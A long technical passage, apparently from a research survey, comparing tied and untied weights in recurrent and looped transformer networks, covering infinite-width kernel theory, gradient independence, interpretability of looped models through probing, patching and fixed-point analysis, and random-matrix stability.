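This argument needs a wide network because r depends on the particular draw of W. Since r comes from a sum over all the neurons, it becomes predictable when there are many of them. The third use of W involves two earlier results instead of one, and each later use adds another. After ten uses at width 1,000, we know what W does in at most ten directions, and in the other 990 or more it is still as random as a new matrix.

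### What is equal and what is not

A small example shows both effects. Suppose a network's state before activation, z, follows the rule zₜ = W φ(zₜ₋₁), where φ is ReLU and the weights have variance 2/n. The entries of z₀ are standard normal and independent of W, and the network receives no further input. ReLU sets about half the entries to zero, which halves the average square, and the factor of 2 in the weight variance restores it. Each entry therefore has variance 1 at every step, whether the weights are tied or not.

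The correlations between steps are another matter. The states z₀ and z₁ are uncorrelated, but ReLU never gives a negative number, so φ(z₀) and φ(z₁) still point partly in the same direction. The cosine of the angle between them is 1/π, or about 0.32. If the network uses the same W again, the splitting argument gives

z₂ = 0.32 z₁ + a fresh random part with variance 0.90

The copy of z₁ contributes a variance of 0.10, which brings the total back to 1. The next states overlap more, because z₁ and z₂ are already correlated when ReLU acts on them. In general, if two states have correlation ρ, their correlation one step later is

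ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ] / π

Starting from zero, this formula gives the following values.

| Quantity | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each entry, at any step | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of z₀ and z₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of z₁ and z₂ | 0.32 | 0 |
| Correlation of z₂ and z₃ | 0.49 | 0 |
| Correlation of z₃ and z₄ | 0.60 | 0 |

In this example the correlation depends only on the earlier of the two steps. The states z₁ and z₁₀ also have a correlation of 0.32, because z₀ is uncorrelated with z₉, just as it is with z₁. At later steps, more of the state stays the same from one step to the next.

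The formula is a special case of an equation in Segadlo, Epping and colleagues (2021), in *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks*. They used methods from statistical physics to derive one set of equations for both kinds of network. If C(s, t) is the covariance between a neuron's states at steps s and t after the start, and no new input arrives, then

C(s, t) = M(s, t) × [σ_b² + g² × average of φ(zₛ₋₁) φ(zₜ₋₁)]

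Here g²/n is the variance of the weights, and σ_b² is the variance of the biases, which are random constants added to each neuron. The two architectures differ only in the factor M. If the weights and biases are tied, M is 1 for every pair of steps s and t. If they are untied, M is 1 when s = t and 0 otherwise.

Calculating C(3, 3) requires only C(2, 2), which in turn requires only C(1, 1). The calculation doesn't use covariances between different steps, so the single-step values are the same for the tied and untied networks. The covariance between the states that two different inputs produce at the same step is also the same for both, even when each input is a whole sequence. An output layer that reads only the last step therefore has the same kernel in both networks. Bayesian prediction with such an output layer, which averages the answers of all the random networks consistent with the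 training data, also gives the same predictions for both.

Physicists had long used the annealed approximation, which treats a recurrent network as if it drew new weights at every step. Segadlo and colleagues' result justifies this for anything measured at a single step. But when a network gives an output after every word, the covariances between those outputs depend on the covariances between steps, which the untied kernel leaves out.

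Even the correlations between steps can disappear if the activation function is odd, meaning that φ(−u) = −φ(u), as with the hyperbolic tangent. Two uncorrelated states then give outputs that do not overlap on average, so no correlation arises. This requires that the input arrive only at the start and that the network have either no bias or a new one at each step. If a simple recurrent network receives the same input at every step through the same matrix U, its steps are correlated even with an odd function. Many looped transformers inject their input in a similar way.

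Segadlo and colleagues checked their equations on random networks of width 2,000 run for 30 steps. They averaged over 100 networks and tried both ReLU and an odd activation function. The averages agreed with the theory, including for the nonzero correlations in the tied ReLU networks.

### Where the transpose breaks the argument

So far the network has only multiplied by W. Backpropagation calculates derivatives by working backwards from the output, multiplying by the transpose Wᵀ instead. This affects training and any explanation method based on derivatives.

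The equation b = Wa also reveals something about Wᵀ. For any vector d, the overlap between a and Wᵀd equals the overlap between b and d. Splitting the product as before gives

Wᵀd = [(b·d)/(a·a)] a + a fresh random part

When the network used W twice, the amount of repetition depended on how much the two inputs to W overlapped. Now it depends on how much d overlaps with b, an output of W. In backpropagation the network often calculates d from b, so this overlap can be large. The repeated part also points along a, whose entries may be ReLU outputs and so need not be normally distributed.

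Yang's *Scaling Limits* paper gives a counterexample to this view. The network multiplies an input x by a random n × n matrix W whose entries have variance 1/n, squares and halves each entry of the result, and adds them up. Its gradient with respect to x is WᵀWx. Averaged over random weights, this gradient is x, but the average would be zero if the backward step used an independent copy of W. The squared length of the gradient is also about twice what independence would give, because reusing W adds x to a random part of about the same length. Making the network wider does not reduce either error.

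Researchers had nevertheless been using the gradient independence assumption, which treats Wᵀ during backpropagation as a random matrix independent of W. Schoenholz and colleagues introduced it in 2017 because it led to good predictions. Yang proved that it gives correct results in the infinite-width limit if the readout weights, which turn the last state into the output, have mean zero and are independent of all the other weights.

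The reason is that backpropagation starts at the output, so each entry of d carries a factor from the readout. If these factors have random signs unrelated to b, the terms of b·d largely cancel and the repeated part vanishes. In the counterexample, every readout weight is 1 and each term of b·d is a square, so nothing cancels. A network that averages its last layer has the same problem. A readout that copies earlier weights also violates the condition. Some language models have such a readout because they use the same table to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into predictions. Training also violates the condition, since it adjusts the readout and the other weights together.

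The gradients are still predictable when the condition fails. Yang's general rule replaces Wᵀ with an independent copy and adds a correction, which is a weighted sum of the vectors that W has already multiplied, with coefficients given by the theory. The rule also covers networks that use the transpose in their forward pass, such as autoencoders that compress data with W and reconstruct it with Wᵀ. Exact calculation in the limit is therefore still possible with shared weights, but it has to account for every earlier use of the matrix.

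Yang tested the simpler theory, which assumes an independent readout, by running randomly initialised LSTMs (a gated recurrent architecture) with 1,000 neurons for 100 steps and then backpropagating through the last 20. The predicted gradient sizes matched the measured averages so closely that the curves could not be told apart.

### Training that barely moves the weights

Alemohammad, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel*, extend the comparison to training. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For each weight, one multiplies the derivatives of the output on the two examples, and the kernel is the sum of these products. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, the kernel hardly changes during training, so its starting value and the network's starting outputs determine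 the whole course of training.

Their Theorem 3 states that tied and untied recurrent networks converge to the same tangent kernel when the input sequences have the same length. This is surprising at first. If each sequence has T steps, the derivative with respect to a tied weight is a sum of T terms, one for each use, so multiplying the derivatives for two examples gives T² terms, while the untied network has only T.

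Each of the T² terms is the product of the overlap between the states entering W at two steps and the overlap between the backward signals (the derivatives of the output with respect to the state) at those steps. In a tied network, the states at different steps overlap. If the readout meets Yang's condition, however, the backward signals overlap only when the two steps are equally far from the end of their sequences. For sequences of equal length, only the terms that pair each step with itself remain, and these are the same T terms as in the untied network.

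The theorem does not extend to sequences of unequal length. With sequences of five and seven steps, the backward signal at step 1 of the shorter sequence overlaps with that at step 3 of the longer one. The tied network uses the same matrix at both steps, so the states there can also be correlated and the term for this pair of steps is nonzero, whereas it is zero in the untied network.

Since the outputs also start with the same distribution, very wide tied and untied networks should learn the same thing on average from sequences of equal length. But the result assumes very mild training, in which the total change in the weights stays bounded as the network gets wider, while the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to n. The internal states hardly change, and the network learns through tiny adjustments to a very large number of weights. When training changes the states substantially,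 Bauer and colleagues find that the two kernels coincide only if the learning signal is weak enough.

Alemohammad and colleagues' own results suggest that ordinary recurrent networks are some way from the infinite-width limit. Across 56 small time-series classification tasks, a classifier using the limit's kernel averaged 80% accuracy, while trained ReLU recurrent networks with the same kind of random initialization and 50 to 500 neurons per layer averaged 56%. The kernel classifier was also trained differently, so width alone may not explain the gap, but a network at the limit would presumably have scored closer to 80%.

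### How quickly finite networks approach the limit

Segadlo and colleagues measured how far the outputs of finite networks were from the predicted Gaussian distribution, using 2,000 random draws of the weights for each setting. Both kinds of network approached the prediction quickly as they got wider, but at about 15 steps or more, recurrent networks were further from it than feedforward networks of the same width.

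A recurrent network that repeats one matrix has n² independent random weights to average over, compared with 15n² in a network with fifteen separate matrices. If one matrix happens to amplify the state slightly more than average, an untied network will probably offset this at another layer, but a tied network repeats the deviation every time it applies the matrix.

They also calculated the leading correction for finite width. In any particular network, the kernel entry for a step paired with itself differs a little from its infinite-width value. The variance of this difference shrinks like 1/n for both architectures. Each step contributes to the variance in both networks, and in the tied network each pair of correlated steps contributes as well. For the ReLU example above with a width of 1,000, their formula gives these typical deviations.

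| Steps | Untied | Tied |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 21% |
| 10 | 22% | 46% |

Alemohammad and colleagues, by contrast, reported that tied and untied networks converged to their tangent kernel at similar rates. They tested sequences of five steps, where the difference would be easy to miss. The kernels differ, so the comparison is rough, but the two findings are compatible if the penalty for tying weights grows with the number of steps.

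The deviations can be large even when the weights are smaller than in the ReLU example. Segadlo and colleagues found that recurrent networks with a width of 1,000 and a weight variance of 1.73/n departed visibly from the theory within 30 steps. Individual neurons tended to stay near their own nonzero values. Wider networks matched the theory better, and the theory became accurate as the width approached 10,000.

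All of these theorems hold the number of steps fixed while the width grows, so they guarantee nothing about a network of given width that repeats its matrix hundreds of times.

### Why the limit does not answer ARC's question

Some of the infinite-width results hold for individual networks. Yang proved that in almost every sufficiently wide random network, averages over the neurons, such as the average squared state, are close to the predicted values. But a single output depends on the particular weights, and the theory gives only its distribution across networks.

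ARC, however, needs the average over inputs. In the ReLU example, let the random input be z₀ and the output be one entry of z₃. This output has mean 0 and variance 1 when averaged over weights, so the best guess for a particular network's average over inputs is 0 if we don't look at its weights.

The kernel also gives the error of that guess. Two independent inputs start out uncorrelated, and the correlation between the states they produce grows by the same formula as before, to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three steps. This correlation is the same for tied and untied networks because it compares states at the same step. A correlation of 0.60 means that about 60% of the output's variance comes from which network was drawn and 40% from which input it received. Guessing 0 therefore has a mean squared error of 0.60. Running the network once on a random input and using that output as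 the estimate lowers the error to 0.40.

On ARC's problem, the infinite-width theory does worse than a single sampled run, even though it perfectly describes the distribution over networks. It does just as badly for feedforward networks, which is why Wu and colleagues needed an algorithm that uses the actual weights.

The theory might still help to show that their algorithm works on recurrent networks, because Gaussian conditioning keeps track of what earlier uses of W reveal. But with K = 3, a proof has to establish a mean squared error of order 1/n³, and the infinite-width theorems leave out everything that vanishes as n grows. Segadlo and colleagues found that tied and untied networks already differ in their 1/n corrections. An algorithm that reads W might account for that difference automatically, but proving it would require tracking the effects of reuse through several further orders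 in 1/n.

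## The view that interpretability tools carry over, loop by loop

Researchers who study looped transformers usually want to understand how one trained model works. They read its states, change some of them and see how this affects the output. These methods don't require each layer to have its own weights, so the researchers think weight sharing changes little except that each measurement must be labelled by loop as well as by layer. Weight sharing even makes some questions easier to answer, because repeating the same layers creates regularities that an ordinary network lacks.

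### Why the tools apply

An unrolled looped transformer is an ordinary computational graph, a chart of which numbers the network computes from which others. Ouro runs its 24 layers four times, so its graph has 96 virtual layers. If a researcher patches the state after virtual layer 30 (layer 6 on the second loop), nothing before that point changes, so any change in the output comes from the patch. The same reasoning would apply to a model with 96 separate layers.

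The researcher has to intervene in one loop at a time. The attention step of each layer consists of several heads, each with its own pattern of which tokens it takes information from. Switching off one of Ouro's heads for the whole run removes it from all four loops, so the result doesn't show in which loop the head mattered. The researcher can test whether it matters in the second loop, for example, by switching it off only there.

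Weight sharing also makes some comparisons easier. In an ordinary transformer, the third head of layer 6 has no particular relation to the third head of layer 7. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) studied an image classifier that applies a single block twelve times, so they could follow the same head, neuron or direction in the weights through all twelve passes without first working out which parts of different layers correspond.

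### States that settle into a cycle

Blayney and colleagues looked for regularities of this kind in their 128-loop runs of four looped models, mostly on 256 grade-school maths problems. For every earlier loop, they measured how far each layer's output was from its value at the last loop, which they treated as an approximate end point. In Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, the distance quickly shrank to almost nothing, while Ouro's states kept drifting.

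A looped model that settles does not come to rest at a single state. Suppose the block has two layers, B₁ and B₂, and a complete pass returns the state X to itself:

B₂(B₁(X)) = X

Write Y for B₁(X), the state between the two layers. Then

B₁(B₂(Y)) = B₁(B₂(B₁(X))) = B₁(X) = Y

so Y also comes back after each complete pass. The network alternates between X and Y, which may be very different from each other. A block of six layers goes round six such states, and Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic trajectory.

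The attention patterns have to settle as well. If X now stands for the state that enters a particular layer and A(X) for the attention pattern the layer computes from it, then

‖A(Xₜ) − A(Xₜ₋₁)‖ ≤ c ‖Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁‖

where t counts loops and the constant c depends on the layer's attention weights and on the maximum size of its inputs. When the state hardly changes from one loop to the next, neither does the pattern. This holds because the layer uses the same weights each time. In an untied network, the next layer could attend to completely different tokens even if the state had not changed at all.

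In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens were exceptions, with states that circled among several values or moved steadily in one direction. The share was 0.14% when the prompt began with a long description of the assistant's character. Blayney and colleagues set the thresholds for these categories by eye, but other thresholds also gave small percentages.

Whether a model settles depends a good deal on its design. In tests on randomly initialised 12-layer models, every version without input injection was unstable. Most versions with it were stable, but Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps, which rescale the state, still prevented settling.

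### Each loop repeats the stages of a feedforward model

Earlier research had found that ordinary transformers work in stages. Some layers mainly mix information between tokens, the middle layers hold the representations most useful for other tasks, and the last layers refine the next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues asked how a looped model arranges these stages.

To measure mixing, they calculated how evenly each token spreads its attention over the tokens before it, from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (spread evenly). For the other two stages, they applied their probes and lens to multiple-choice science questions.

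Mixing rose and fell in the same way within every loop, and each layer's mixing score soon became nearly constant from loop to loop. Probe accuracy tended to peak in the middle of the block, and lens accuracy rose towards its end. In most of the models, one loop looked like a complete pass through a comparable feedforward model.

The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. The retrofitted models inherited their stages from the ordinary transformers they started as, so their resemblance to feedforward models is expected. Ouro did not start as an ordinary transformer, yet its mixing profile was close to the Llama family's. Parcae resembled a control model with the same architecture and parameter count that ran its block only once. Huginn matched no feedforward model the researchers knew of, which they attribute to its repeated normalisation of the state.

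The loops differ somewhat from one another. Ouro has no closing layers, so the end of each loop produces something close to a prediction. The first layers of the next loop then turn the state back into a form the middle layers can use. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose sharply for about ten loops before levelling off, so the early loops were adding information even though each went through similar stages.

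Drifting and settling models differ most when they run for more loops than in training. Llama's stages stayed the same at any number of loops, whereas Ouro's became less and less like those it had learned. To test whether stability was the cause, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which a number, ρ, controlled how much of the state carried over from one loop to the next. They trained the models with eight loops on average and at most 16. With ρ = 0.25, the stages hardly changed up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and predictions got worse beyond the trained range. Since the models were otherwise nearly identical, this is good evidence that stable states keep the stages from drifting.

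### How much one loop does

Mixing scores describe a layer's general behaviour, but not which calculation a loop performs. That calculation is hard to identify using ordinary text, which has no agreed list of correct intermediate steps. Several groups have therefore trained small looped transformers on artificial tasks in which every step has a known answer.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) used a path-following task in *Inside the Loop*. The prompt contains the arrows of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, a starting node and a number of hops, and the model has to output the node that many hops from the start. Four hops from node 3, for example, might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. Training scored only the model's final output, not the intermediate nodes.

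Sesodia and colleagues then trained probes on the state after every layer to recover each node on the path. In many runs, the nodes became readable one after another. The pace depended on how many loops the model had. Typical results on eight-hop questions were as follows.

| Layers in block | Loops | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | about one hop per loop, finished by loop 12 |
| 4 | 8 | two loops for the first hop, then mostly one hop per loop |
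| 8 | 4 | several hops within a single loop |

One of the two-layer models did not fit the pattern. It reached the answer by loop 10, although hops 2 to 7 never became readable.

The model might not use a node that can be read from its state, so the researchers also patched states. They replaced the four-layer model's state at the answer position with one from a run that had started elsewhere on the same cycle. The model then completed the other run's walk. In two of three training runs, this happened every time if the patch came after the second loop or later, and in the third, it happened every time only from the sixth loop on. If the state carried only the current node, a replacement from a prompt with a different cycle should have made the model continue from the new node along the cycle in its own prompt. It did so in only one of five runs, so the state probably carries more than the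 current node.

An untied 32-layer model with eight times as many parameters was harder to follow. It never learned the task at the learning rate that suited the looped model. It usually did at a lower rate, but on four-hop questions the probes typically found none of the nodes along the path until about layer 26, then found all of them within the next few layers.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, also found that training determines how much a model does in each loop. In one of their tasks, the model is given a list of rearrangements of four objects and has to output, at each position, the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The trained models solved the list from left to right, and each loop extended the solved part by a fixed number of positions. This number was almost exactly the minimum needed to finish the list in the loops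 available during training.

| Loops allowed in training for n positions | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

This regularity makes it possible to predict how many loops a model needs. One group of models had trained with about eight loops on lists of 32 positions but solved about two positions per loop, so they should have needed 16 loops. Their accuracy on lists of that length was 69% after eight loops and 97% after 16, but it fell to 78% after 48. Patching confirmed that the advancing boundary between solved and unsolved positions was part of the calculation. When the researchers changed the state at one position, the solved positions were unaffected and the unsolved ones went wrong, and the boundary moved at the model's measured speed.

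In both studies, most of the trained models reused one kind of step, applying it to the next part of the problem. But a loop did not always perform exactly one step, so a researcher cannot assume that loop 5 performs step 5.

The pace can vary even within one model. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained models on a similar path-following task and found that a model advanced mainly one node per loop on some questions and mainly two on others. They then froze one model's weights and trained a linear map to adjust the state just before an extra loop. The map treated each token separately, so it couldn't look up the next node by itself. One version made the model advance one node with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance two with 98.2% accuracy.

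The attention patterns accounted for much of this choice. Wu, Hu and Zhang copied the second layer's patterns from two-hop runs into one-hop runs without changing the content that the heads passed along. This raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The result was clearer in Ouro-2.6B, which they had lightly fine-tuned to track a letter as it passed from person to person. The model answered none of 256 eight-step questions correctly on its own and 251 with a trained map. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads gave 248 correct answers. Copying patterns from the wrong loop gave none, so the loop number matters when patching.

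### What one loop leaves for the next

A step can be reused only if each loop leaves the state in a form the next loop can use. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied this in models that solve longer problems than those in their training data. The main task starts from one entity and follows a list of relations, as in "Ada's teacher's neighbour's employer". The researchers compared two existing model designs, both trained on up to 11 relations.

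The first design receives the input again at every loop and runs one loop per input token. It kept the current entity at the answer position, and its attention moved along the list by one relation per loop. The second design receives the input only once. It stored each new entity at the position of the relation that produced it, so the calculation moved along the list like the solved boundary in the rearrangement task. Both models therefore reused a single rule but stored its results in different places. The designs also differed in other respects, including normalisation, so the comparison doesn't show that input injection caused this difference.

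In the first model, the state of each relation also indicated whether the model had already used it. Liang and colleagues estimated a direction in the space of states by averaging the difference between ready and used relations at positions 5 to 11. At position 14, replacing a relation's state with its used version cut the accuracy of that hop to 9.4%. Adding the direction restored it to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect. A direction found at earlier loops therefore worked at later loops that the model had never reached in training.

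The second model showed a similar difference between fresh and old results. After a few more loops, a lens could still identify a stored entity 96.9% of the time, but the model could hardly use it for the next hop, a change that checking readability alone would have missed. The score for the correct next entity fell from 0.65 with a fresh state to 0.04, and adding a suitable direction raised it to 0.70.

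Patching has a related problem. One of Zhang and colleagues' models corrected a changed value at a solved position within a loop, while in others the damage was permanent. So if a patch has no lasting effect, the state may have been unimportant, or later loops may have repaired it. Checking the state again one loop later would distinguish the two.

Reuse has limits when the input gets longer. On lists with 30 tokens, the first of Liang and colleagues' models got only 5.5% of the hops from 12 to 19 right. Replacing its state at the answer position with the state from the same loop on a matching 20-token list raised this to 83.6%. The rule still worked, but the longer input had degraded the state it acted on.

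### Fixed points and the Jacobian

Analysis of repeated computation is much older than looped language models. In 2012, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, described a method for recurrent networks that depends on the network applying the same map at every step. Write F for this map, so that the state h becomes F(h) one step later. The method first looks for fixed points by minimising

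q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²

which is zero exactly when F leaves h where it is. The search starts from many states that the network visits while doing its task. It can find unstable fixed points too, which the network moves away from and would almost never reach by simply running.

The next step is to linearise, which means approximating F by a linear map close to a fixed point h*. For a small deviation δ,

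F(h* + δ) ≈ h* + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian, the table of how much each neuron's next value changes when each neuron's present value changes slightly. If δ lies along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies it by λ, and t steps multiply it by λᵗ. Deviations shrink if the absolute value of λ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Complex eigenvalues make the state rotate around the fixed point. (Sussillo and Barak's own networks run in continuous time, where the sign of the eigenvalue's real part decides instead.)

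Two neurons are enough to see how this explains a computation. Suppose that each neuron keeps its own value and inhibits the other at half strength, with no further input:

h₁ ← tanh(h₁ − 0.5 h₂)

h₂ ← tanh(h₂ − 0.5 h₁)

The weight matrix W has the rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.5, for deviations that move the two neurons equally in opposite directions, and 0.5, for deviations that move them equally in the same direction. The slope of tanh at a fixed point is 1 minus the neuron's squared value. At (0, 0) this slope is 1, so J equals W. The other two fixed points satisfy h₁ = −h₂ = tanh(1.5 h₁), so the neurons' values are about ±0.86. The slope there is about 0.26, so J is about 0.26 times W.

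| Fixed point (h₁, h₂) | Eigenvalues of J | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 and 0.5 | move away as the neurons separate |
| (0.86, −0.86) | 0.39 and 0.13 | move closer |
| (−0.86, 0.86) | 0.39 and 0.13 | move closer |

This network is a one-bit memory. If h₁ starts slightly above h₂, the state ends at (0.86, −0.86), and if it starts slightly below, the state ends at (−0.86, 0.86). Starting from (0.1, 0), the linear approximation predicts that the difference between the neurons will grow from 0.1 to 0.15 in one step and that their sum will shrink from 0.1 to 0.05. The exact values are 0.1496 and 0.0497.

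Sussillo and Barak found the same structure in a trained network of 1,000 neurons that remembered three bits. It had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, and 16 others with a single unstable direction. They tested the explanation by gradually strengthening an input pulse meant to flip one bit. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to one of the unstable points, until it crossed to the other memory. Neuroscientists still use the method, and *JEDI* (2026) applied a version of it to models of motor cortex recordings.

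The method would make little sense for an untied network. If every layer has its own matrix, the next layer will usually change a state that one layer leaves unchanged, and the powers λᵗ no longer describe how the state evolves. Classical recurrent networks also cause some difficulty, because a new input at each step changes the map. Researchers avoid this by holding the input constant, often at zero. A looped transformer's input doesn't change between loops, so its map stays the same throughout a given prompt, and in this respect the method suits it better than the recurrent networks it was made for.

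The Jacobian's size is a bigger obstacle. With 1,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers per token, the state has about two million entries and the Jacobian has about four trillion. Researchers can estimate its largest eigenvalues without writing out the whole matrix, or they can study a simpler part of the map. Blayney and colleagues studied only the linear part that carries the state from loop to loop in several retrofitted models. Its spectral radius was 0.48 for Llama and 0.52 for OLMo-2, so this part shrinks old states. This analysis leaves out the attention and feedforward steps, so it isn't enough to establish that the whole block is stable.

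The theory behind linearisation also applies only near a fixed point, and a looped model may do its most important computation before its state gets that close. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that the linear version behaves qualitatively like the original network near the fixed point, provided that no deviation is exactly on the border between growing and shrinking.

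### Whether these are the easy cases

Zhang and colleagues turn this last point into a general objection. Once a model has reached a fixed point, skipping a loop changes nothing, and every loop has the same Jacobian and attention patterns. This is true of any fixed point by definition, so finding that late loops resemble one another reveals very little about how the model reached its answer.

They demonstrated the problem with 64 small models trained on two simple tasks, including tracking whether the number of ones in a list is odd or even. All the models were perfect on inputs of the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 50 models with enough correct answers to test, skipping one loop never changed a correct answer. No measure of similarity between loops correlated more than weakly with performance on longer inputs.

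Measurements from the early loops did much better. On the four-object rearrangement task, Zhang and colleagues took lists of the longest length used in training and measured how much of a list each model solved within its loop budget. This measure ranked a model that did well on longer lists above one that did badly 94% of the time. The similarity of consecutive states, a late measurement, did so only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. But the same similarity measure did separate good models from bad ones on a task with a larger set of rearrangements, so late measurements can be useful.

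This weakens part of Blayney and colleagues' evidence. Llama settles within a few loops, so its later stages stay constant largely automatically. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the model settles at all, or that each loop resembles a feedforward model. Ouro gives some independent support, because each layer's attention pattern stayed similar over eight loops even though the states never settled.

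Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, measured how often tokens settle in several models, counting a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first. In Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted OLMo-2, 98% to 100% of tokens settled. In Ouro, 93% to 96% settled in the larger version but only 10% to 19% in the smaller one. Fixed-point analysis therefore applies to few tokens in the smaller version, although patching and probing remain available.

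The objection that the tasks are too small is harder to answer. The models in the three circuit studies have at most about 26 million parameters, and the researchers knew in advance what each intermediate step should be. Sesodia and colleagues do not claim that the same staircase would form in a language model trained on ordinary text. Olszowiec and colleagues found that most answer tokens in six of their eight models had their final value after the first loop, which leaves little room for a visible step-by-step calculation.

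Even an artificial task can have a solution that skips the expected steps. Liang and colleagues trained models to repeat the calculation "multiply by the next number and add 1", keeping only the remainder after division by 50. Some models solved longer problems although their early intermediate values were hard to recover. This is possible because different intermediate values can lead to the same result. If the next number is 10, 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so a model that can see the whole list doesn't need to distinguish them. Probes for the expected intermediate values would find little, and the researcher would need to guess what the model tracks instead. The same difficulty arises with untied networks, but it means that the neat results on path-following are not representative of what a looped model might do.

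### What would count against the view

If a head does one job in the first loop and another in the third, a researcher can describe it separately for each loop, just as two heads in an untied model would need separate descriptions. These descriptions by layer and loop would fail on new inputs if a head's role in a given loop changed from prompt to prompt in ways that measurements at that loop did not predict.

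To look for changing roles in their eight language models, Olszowiec and colleagues recorded eight statistics about where each head in the last layer of the repeated block attends. They compared how far these statistics moved between loops with how far apart different heads were, so that 0 means a fixed role and 1 means no separate identity. The results ranged from 0.02 in the retrofitted OLMo-2 to 0.44 in the smaller Ouro. About half of the movement was drift shared by all heads, and removing it lowered Ouro's figure to 0.24. Ouro's remaining movement was almost the same on every prompt (correlations of at least 0.95), so a per-loop description could account for it. The changes were less consistent in the models that receive their input at every loop (correlations between 0.29 and 0.69), but their heads also moved less. These statistics cover only one layer of each model and don't measure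 what the heads contribute to the output.

Image models show larger changes. In Byra and colleagues' classifier, the head that best picked out the main object was most accurate around the middle of the twelve steps, then got worse while classification accuracy kept rising. The images that most strongly activated individual neurons also changed, from simple textures at early steps to more structured patterns later. *SpiralFormer* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a looped language model that processes text at several resolutions, the largest changes in attention between loops were concentrated in particular heads. Both groups found these changes by measuring each step separately, so the results are evidence against assuming that a head or neuron has a fixed role, but not against analysing loop by loop.

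Wu, Hu and Zhang's steering experiment comes closer to a counterexample. The same block, at the same loop, advanced one hop or two depending on the state that entered it, so a table of what each loop does would have been wrong in one of these cases. The researchers could still explain much of the difference by comparing attention patterns, but they had to look at the state as well as the loop number.

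A fairer test would compare looped and untied models of the same depth and accuracy. Researchers would use one set of prompts to describe each head's role at each virtual layer, then predict the effect of switching the head off there on new prompts. If the predictions were consistently worse for the looped model, weight sharing itself would be making the analysis harder. In the closest study to this, by Sesodia and colleagues, the looped model's steps were easier to find than the untied model's.

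## How many repetitions a random weight matrix can stand

The theorems that equate wide tied and untied networks fix the number of steps and let the width grow. A real network has a fixed width, and its developers can run it for any number of loops, so it matters how the loop count compares with the width. Random matrix theory gives a fairly precise answer for the simplest case, a network without an activation function that multiplies its state by the same random matrix at every step. Looped transformers differ from that network in several ways, most importantly in their residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input and make weight sharing matter even at infinite width.

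### Powers and products of random matrices

Without an activation function, t steps of a tied network multiply the starting state by the power Wᵗ, while an untied network of the same depth multiplies it by a product of t separate matrices. Burda, Nowak and Swiech (2012), in *New spectral relations between products and powers of isotropic random matrices*, proved that the power and the product have the same eigenvalue distribution when the matrices are isotropic and infinitely large. Isotropic matrices have no preferred direction, and the standard example is a matrix of independent normal entries.

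If those entries have variance 1/n, the eigenvalues of a large matrix spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 in the complex plane, so the fraction with absolute value below r is r². Raising the matrix to the power t raises each eigenvalue to the power t, so the fraction becomes r^(2/t). With r = 0.5, the fraction is 25% for one matrix and 63% for either its cube or the product of three separate matrices.

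Burda and colleagues stress that this holds only in the limit of large matrices. They simulated matrices of size 200 and compared the cube of one matrix with the product of three. The limiting distribution stops abruptly at radius 1, but some simulated eigenvalues lay slightly outside it. There the power and the product differed, and the product was closer to the limit. The discrepancy is small, but it affects the largest eigenvalues, which repetition amplifies most.

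After two steps the effect is negligible. As in the earlier two-step example, tying the weights allows two extra pairings, but these contribute only when all the weights involved are the same entry on the diagonal of W. The mean squared growth is therefore

tied: 1 + 2/n²  untied: 1

At a width of 1,024, the difference is about two parts in a million.

### Why about √n steps are enough

A variance of 1/n is a common choice for the starting weights of a linear layer, known as Glorot initialisation. In an untied linear network it keeps the average squared length of the state constant at any depth. Bar, Seleznova and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences*, show that it is unsafe for a recurrent network that runs for long enough. The spectral radius of W does tend to 1 as the width grows, but it approaches 1 from above. For a real matrix of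 width n, its expected value is roughly

1 + √(ρ/4n) − 0.116/√(4ρn), where ρ = ln[n / (2π (ln n)²)]

At n = 1,024, ρ is about 1.22 and the expected radius is about 1.016. A state along the top eigenvector then grows as follows.

| Steps | Growth along the top direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.016 |
| 32 (√n) | 1.6 |
| 200 | 22 |

Ignoring slowly changing logarithmic factors, the excess over 1 is proportional to 1/√n. Since (1 + a/√n)ᵗ is close to e^(at/√n), the growth becomes substantial once t is a few times √n.

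An untied network of the same width remains stable for many more layers. Each fresh Gaussian matrix multiplies the squared length of the state by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n, so the mean squared length stays constant. Instability first appears in the mean fourth power of the length, which grows by a factor of 1 + 2/n per layer and takes about 355 layers to double at width 1,024. Earlier work that Bar and colleagues cite also finds that fourth moments in feedforward networks explode at a depth of order n.

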